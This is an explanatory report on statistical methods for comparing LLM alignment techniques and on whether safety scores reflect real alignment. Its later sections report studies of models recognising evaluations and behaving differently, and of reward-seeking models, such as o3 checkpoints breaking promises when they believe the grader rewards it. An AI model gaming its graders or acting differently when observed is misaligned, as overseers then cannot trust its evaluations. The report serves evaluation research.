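Two equally good alignment methods will rarely get the same score, because chance affects scores in three ways. The test uses one set of questions, and another equally suitable set could give different scores. Each training run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. And if the tester runs the same test again, the model's answers and the judge's grades may change.

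### Chance in the choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the score the model would get on the larger set of problems the benchmark samples. About 95% of the time, the two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. For a score of 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is 1.4 points and the 95% margin is 2.7 points.

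A difference between two models combines the errors of both scores:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

For two models near 50% on GSM8K, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3.8 points. For two models that each answer about 10% of the prompts in a 200-prompt safety test, it is about 5.9 points. The hypothetical Heron-8B and Plover-8B answered 6% and 12% of harmful requests. With 200 requests, that six-point gap would barely exceed its margin of 5.6 points. With 100 requests, the margin would be 7.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

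The same formula can provide error bars for papers that report none. On StrongREJECT's 313 requests, B-DPO outperformed DPO by 8.0 points for Qwen2, more than the margin of error of about 5.1, but by only 3.2 points for Mistral, less than the margin of about 7.0.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption by putting one harmful request into many wordings. Suppose a test has 100 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treats the ten wordings of a request alike. The test then contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and using $n = 1{,}000$ makes the standard error about three times too small. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly scores within a group vary together. For Anthropic models, the clustered error was 1.9 times the simple error on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem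 in several languages, and three times the simple error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage.

The usual standard error formula also fails on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers none of 100 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain never to answer one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.) The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%.

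### Comparing the models question by question

The margin of 3.8 points is calculated as if the two models had answered different questions. Normally both answer the same questions, and they tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose that on GSM8K model A alone solves 60 problems and model B alone solves 40. A is ahead by 20 problems, or 1.5 points. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

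$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

This gives $p \approx 0.046$, so two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven a little under 5% of the time. For models scoring near 50%, the unpaired test gives $p \approx 0.44$ for the same gap, which is not significant. The paired result is borderline, since an exact version of the test gives $p \approx 0.057$.

The fewer problems the models disagree on, the smaller the gap a paired test can detect:

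| GSM8K problems that only one model solves | Gap needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 2.7 points |
| 660 | 3.8 points |

The bottom row applies to two models that each score 50% and whose successes are unrelated. The middle row uses the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of one model's own score. Wang (2025) found this was usually true across the more than 100,000 pairs of models examined in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang expects closely related models, such as those in a controlled comparison, to allow still smaller margins. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for win rates or safety scores.

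### Repeated answers and verdicts

Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in small reasoning models. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation over three runs was only 0.3 points.

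Several teams had trained that 1.5B model further with reinforcement learning. Open-RS1's developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on some benchmarks, but the model averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024 in the retest. Of these models, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also found that moving a model to different hardware could change its AIME score by up to 8 points.

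Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's 198-question example, the smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. Further answers would help less and less, because they don't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, as a shortcut for reducing variation. This is because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. The results also still aren't fully repeatable, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to details of how servers and graphics cards carry out the calculations.

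Judges also add noise, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) warns that some of the variation it found between runs may come from the judge rather than the models. Repeating the judgments reduces this noise but not a judge's systematic errors.

### Differences between training runs

A paired test with many answers per question can show that one trained model is better than another at this kind of question, but not that its training method is better, because a second run of the same method would have produced a different model.

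In Li's study, three KTO runs at 1.5B with different seeds scored 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2% on GSM8K. The lowest and highest are 4.3 points apart, enough for an unpaired test to show a significant difference between two models trained with the same method. Comparing the two extremes makes a significant result more likely, but a researcher with one run per method could not know where in the range each run fell.

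Other recent papers report spreads that are just as large. In *CaveBench* (2026), two KTO runs of Qwen3.5-9B that started from the same SFT model and used the same data scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with new seeds and found that training runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests.

The three sources of error can be put into one approximate formula. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models with each method and has each model answer $n$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the difference between the two methods' average scores is roughly

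$$\frac{2\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nKR}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between training runs of one method, $\omega^2$ is how much the gap between the methods varies from question to question, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of repeated answers to one question. More questions shrink the second and third terms but leave the first untouched. If $\tau$ is 2 points, the first term alone gives a 95% margin of 5.5 points with one run per method, and about 2.5 points with five. A spread of 2 points is realistic, since Li's corrected KTO and SimPO runs at 1.5B both had a standard deviation of about 2.2. (Li gives 1.8, from a formula that understates the spread when there are only three runs.)

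The spread also depends on the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five post-training sequences on three models with three seeds each, and the typical standard deviation of its main score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. So a researcher can't assume that a new method varies as little as DPO did in someone else's paper.

Readers should check what a paper means by "seeds". In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the five seeds are five rounds of sampled answers. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the three seeds are separate preference-training runs. Only separate training runs measure how much a method's results vary from one training run to the next. Neither kind of seed measures how much results depend on the choice of questions, because the questions stay the same throughout,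 as *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) points out about its own repeated runs.

Training runs can also be paired by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculated DPO's improvement over SFT separately for each of five seeds. The improvement varied across seeds by much less than its average size, which is good evidence that DPO helped on that task.

### The seed error in Li's study

Li's original runs were copies of one another because of an error involving DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that ordered the training examples. It uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes another, and Li's code never did. Every run of a method therefore started from the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order.

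DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% under all three seeds. Reported as an average with a standard deviation of zero, this would look very precise. After the correction, three DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. At 3B, one corrected run scored 16.5% and another 12.4%.

Li suspects that other studies have the same problem. It is easy to check for, because runs with different seeds should have different training losses.

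### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also tested whether any of 19 DPO variants improves on the original. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and each variant, using five seeds per method, for a total of 100 runs. Each variant used its published default settings. Li compared each variant's average GSM8K score with DPO's using Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods' scores to have different spreads.

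Nineteen comparisons give chance many opportunities. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one would reach $p < 0.05$ with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. The table shows DPO and the variants with the lowest $p$-values.

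| Method | Average | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

Under the strict Bonferroni correction, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections, Holm's and Benjamini and Hochberg's. Applying either to Li's $p$-values gives the same result.

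Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. The experiment is too small to support this. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for differences of one point or more, or 0.8 standard deviations. A standard power calculation gives very different figures for five runs per method:

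| | Without correction | With Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Power to detect 0.8 standard deviations | 20% | About 2% |
| Difference needed for 80% power | 2.0 standard deviations | 3.4 standard deviations |
| The same, using DPO's spread of 2.27 points | 4.6 points | 7.8 points |

A variant that really was four points better than DPO would therefore probably have failed the test, as ORPO did. The 95% interval for ORPO's lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Widening it to match the Bonferroni threshold gives roughly −2 to +10, which is compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

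To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to run an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance what difference is too small to matter, say one point either way, and then shows that the whole interval lies within those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance. In Li's setting, even detecting a one-point difference with 80% power would take about 80 runs per method before any correction. A DPO run at 1.5B took 20 minutes on one graphics card, so 80 runs would cost about $80 at Li's price of $3 an hour. At 7B, where a run took six hours, they would cost about $1,440.

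The seed error further weakens the result. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical under all five seeds, and Li does not report repeating the 100 runs after fixing the software. Five copies of one run count as one run, so many of the $p$-values don't have their usual meaning. Identical models tested with greedy decoding should also get nearly identical scores, so it is unclear why every method's scores vary between seeds by a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

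The evidence for SimPO's poor result is stronger. In the corrected runs at 1.5B, SimPO's best score was 41.1%, below DPO's worst of 48.2%. This result applies to SimPO with Li's settings, which may have suited it badly.

Mitra's three runs per Gemma model were too few to show a significant difference, because a permutation test on them can't give a $p$-value below 0.10. A software error produced the values near 0.03 in the study's first version.

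### Averages over many benchmarks

Averaging over several benchmarks can make a comparison less precise. For a model near 50%, the standard error is 1.4 points on GSM8K, 3.9 on HumanEval's 164 problems and 9.1 on AIME 2024's 30 problems. The plain average of the three has a standard error of 3.3 points, more than twice that of GSM8K alone, because AIME counts as much as GSM8K. An average can also hide differences. In *CaveBench*, two SimPO runs had the same overall score of 57.2% but were two points apart on one group of questions.

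Counting how many benchmarks each model wins can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, but both leads are within the margin of error, while its 2.5-point loss on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, is significant. Testing on many benchmarks also produces false positives. A researcher who compares two equally good methods on ten independent benchmarks has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

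A small difference can still be informative if it recurs across separate experiments. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average, but it led on all five preference datasets. If the methods were equal and the five results independent, the chance of one method winning all five would be 1/16, or about 6%. This is suggestive, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

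### Choosing the best checkpoint

Picking the best of several checkpoints inflates a score, just as picking the best of several settings does. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.5 points too high on average.

Choosing checkpoints on separate questions avoids this. Averaging results over several checkpoints can also make a difference easier to detect. Wang describes two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at 5%. After averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

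### A minimum reporting standard

Published advice on error bars has grown quickly since Miller's paper, but researchers disagree. Miller considers the usual formula adequate for large tests, but Bowyer and colleagues see no reason to use it when better intervals are just as easy to compute. Miller also advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for each model's performance. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues favour explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

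A paper that claims one alignment method is better than another should report at least the following:

1. The number of questions in each test, and the number of independent groups if some questions are variants of others.
2. The paired difference between the methods with a 95% interval, and the results for each question so that others can check it.
3. The number of answers per question, the temperature, and the number of times the judge graded each answer.
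4. The number of separate training runs per method, the score of each run, and confirmation that changing the seed changed the training.
5. Every method, setting, checkpoint and benchmark tried, how the reported ones were chosen, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
6. The smallest difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting and, if the paper claims that two methods are equal, the bounds it set in advance.

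Three training runs per method are enough to reveal a large spread between runs, but usually too few to rank methods that are two or three points apart. A team that can train only one model per method can still publish a useful comparison if it presents the result as a difference between two trained models rather than between two methods.

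## Does a better score mean a better-aligned model?

An alignment method is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, but a safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable or recognizes that it is being tested. Error bars don't account for these other causes. Invalid attack success rates and judges that reward style can also make scores misleading.

### Safety scores that follow capability

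Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. The capability score of model $i$ is

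$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $v_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

The last step was to calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings of the models, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

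| Relation to capability | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| Strong | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Strong | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Strong | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Weak | Discrim-Eval (bias in decisions) | 0.33 |
| Weak | Calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Weak | HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Negative | MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
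| Negative | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Negative | WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, and MT-Bench because developers report it as a measure of alignment. Tests of refusal under jailbreaks had weak correlations. The study therefore gives much more reason to distrust TruthfulQA or a chat score as evidence of alignment than to distrust HarmBench.

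The negative correlation for WMDP follows from its design, since it tests dangerous knowledge and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more interesting because more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred.

Ren and colleagues point out that a weak correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe actions in a record of an agent's work. Answering "unsafe" every time earns a main score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

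More recent studies have found weaker or less stable links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Wang and colleagues tested both open and closed models on fictional scenarios meant to elicit blackmail or information leaks. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When the set grew to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. On a jailbreak test, it went from 0.08 to 0.34 as the set grew. Both changes could be due to chance, but a correlation measured on models from 2024 is not a safe guide to those from 2026.

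### Matching on capability as well as size

Models of the same size can differ a great deal in capability. On Ren and colleagues' capability scale, Llama 2 7B Chat scores −1.86, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 0.72 and Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 1.10. Falcon 40B Instruct scores 0.54, below the Mistral model, despite being almost six times as large. If Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, its greater capability is enough to explain the result. Greater capability would probably make it do worse on a sycophancy test.

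A lack of capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm tests whether a model that can use tools carries out harmful tasks, and a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks, or tried them and failed. Low capability doesn't guarantee a high safety score, though, since Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and scored only 0.35 for safety.

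One remedy is to work out what safety score a model's capability would predict, and then compare what is left over. Suppose that a researcher gives 40 models a truthfulness test and fits a straight line to the results:

$$\hat{S} = 50 + 8C$$

$C$ is a model's capability score, and $\hat{S}$ is the truthfulness score expected at that capability. The two hypothetical 8B models might compare as follows.

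| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Expected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B | 1.50 | 66 | 62 | +4 |
| Plover-8B | 0.25 | 60 | 52 | +8 |

Heron scores six points higher than Plover on the test, but Plover leads by four points after the scores are corrected for capability.

This conclusion depends heavily on the slope of the line. Heron's corrected lead is $6 - 1.25b$, where $b$ is the slope, so the two models are level if the slope is 4.8. With a slope of 4, Heron would still be one point ahead. A researcher who uses this correction should therefore give a margin of error for the slope.

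*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) made such an adjustment after testing ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success rate, so higher accuracy went with greater safety. Removing each model's average and each language's average changed the correlation to −0.03, so models were no safer in the languages they knew unusually well. But the adjustment also removes overall differences in capability between models, so the result can't show whether those differences affect safety.

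### When the correction misleads

Correcting for capability makes sense if the two models differed in capability before alignment, but it can give absurd results if the alignment method itself changed their capability.

Suppose a new kind of safety training lowers Plover's capability score by 1 and leaves its truthfulness score at 60. The expected score falls by eight points, so Plover's corrected score rises by eight. The model is less capable and no more truthful, but the corrected score makes the training look successful. This could easily happen, because *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) found that safety training with SFT, DPO or both often reduced general ability.

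The opposite error is to give too little credit to a method that improves both accuracy and safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a version designed to preserve safety. When Qwen3-4B was trained on GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA model solved 79.1% of the problems, compared with 72.8% for ordinary LoRA. It also gave fewer harmful answers on safety tests (6.9% compared with 8.5%). If greater ability helps a model avoid harmful answers, correcting the safety scores for accuracy would remove part of SafeLoRA's benefit from the comparison.

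A controlled comparison avoids both errors because every copy of the model has the same capability before alignment training starts. The researcher can report capability and safety after training as two separate results. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant, but warn that researchers have often abandoned such norms once a benchmark became popular.

For released models, correcting for the base model's capability would be better than correcting for the finished model's, though base models are harder to test. Any correction also depends on what the capability score covers. Wang and colleagues used only MMLU and GPQA, so differences in skill with tools could still affect their corrected scores.

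### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models judge whether conversations came from tests or from ordinary use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

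Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) attributes more to size, but it looked for signs of recognition in the models' internal activity instead of asking them for a judgement. Much of the apparent recognition may be a response to format. When the format no longer revealed the answer, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both no better than guessing.

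Alignment training can change how well a model recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined Olmo 3 after each training stage. The base model's internal activity already differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. The difference became clearer after SFT, then stayed about the same through DPO and reinforcement learning.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared Olmo 3 Think 32B with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The second model mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. They also cite research by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that awareness of being tested inflates safety scores.

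These are the same two models whose safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, so test recognition may explain part of that rise, though probably not most of it. In an honesty test run by Heidari and colleagues, the earlier model showed any sign of recognizing the test in only 6.1% of its answers. If the rate was similar on the safety tests, doubling it would affect about six more answers per hundred, too few to produce a gain of almost 15 points. Recognition that the model did not mention could have had a larger effect.

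Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the models may have been reacting to a more serious tone rather than to being observed.

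*Value Leakage* (2026), which studied open and closed models, found a clearer effect. In almost every model tested, telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced how much its own values influenced its answers. Most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test until they were told.

Recognizing a test can also lower a model's safety score. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of ability than when it described the prompt as a test of safety.

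Some of the most worrying evidence comes from closed models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing certain internal features, such as one linked to fake or suspicious content, made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

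### Models that aim to please the grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, so a good alignment score doesn't show which kind a model is.

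The researchers separated them by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer's leadership wanted. They then tested whether each copy would break an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, from a training run without safety training.

| Belief given to the model | Early checkpoint broke promise | Late checkpoint broke promise |
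|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the other checkpoint's on what it believed the grader wanted. Testing both only under the second belief would have ranked the late checkpoint as more honest.

The study also tested two open-weight models on a harmless choice of coding style. On average, gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2. Versions trained to cheat for reward shifted by 86 and 15 points, respectively.

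Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause. If so, PPO and GRPO may carry a risk that offline DPO largely avoids and that ordinary safety scores would not reveal. But the team did not train the same starting model with DPO, so the study provides no direct evidence for preferring one method. DPO on pairs labelled by a judge model could conceivably teach a similar habit.

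### Safety after further fine-tuning

Anyone can continue training an open-weight model, so its safety score at release may not last. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that models aligned with either SFT or DPO could lose many of their refusals after further training on harmless data.

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on such tasks. Harmful answers generally became more common at first, then less common as training continued. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as at the start, and Llama 3.2 1B was less safe. Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the prompts before fine-tuning, usually became safer.

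Some of the measured changes in safety were scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Whether a model became safer could also depend on the benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

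A comparison of alignment methods for open-weight models should therefore include a second safety test, after every copy has had the same ordinary fine-tuning. If PPO scores 95% and DPO 90% at release, but they score 60% and 80% after fine-tuning, a company that expects its customers to fine-tune the model should probably choose DPO.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful because they measure a model's behavior, which is what users encounter. Dangerous advice is no less dangerous to a user when the model has good underlying goals or would have behaved well in a different test.

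Benchmarks are also useful for refuting claims. If a developer says that its method makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably, and a fair, controlled test finds that they refuse fewer, that is strong evidence against the claim. A good score is harder to interpret, because greater capability, test recognition and reward-seeking can all produce one. Reward-seeking was discovered through a better-designed test.

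There is also evidence that some safety scores measure more than capability. After correcting for MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test among 19 models. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests they measure it fairly consistently, though the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Models of similar capability also differed in safety by developer, which is consistent with developers' training choices affecting safety.

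Even an accurate score may measure something other than the model, such as a filter. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, apart from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Their scores are useful to customers of those services but don't measure the alignment methods, and someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no such filter unless they add one.

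### Different meanings of "aligned"

Comparing two models also requires deciding what alignment means. Feuer and colleagues propose that one model is better aligned than another if it does better on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. In their experiments, DPO lowered world knowledge in all three models, so by this definition it made none of them better aligned. Ren and colleagues would count world knowledge as a capability and leave it out.

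Developers also disagree about when a model should refuse. Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as the only safe response, but Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers increasingly question this assumption. A model could instead respond to a harmful request with general information, a warning or a source of help, as long as the answer doesn't enable harm.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues graded the same answers for both compliance and harm. Models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some answers were safe without being refusals. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

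Suppose Heron's developer wants the model to refuse every question about drug overdoses, while Plover's developer wants it to explain the warning signs and urge the person to call for help. Heron would score higher on a benchmark that counts refusals, but Plover could score higher on one that also credits useful safety information. Both models may be doing what their developers intended, so a researcher who ranks them should state which refusal policy the ranking assumes.
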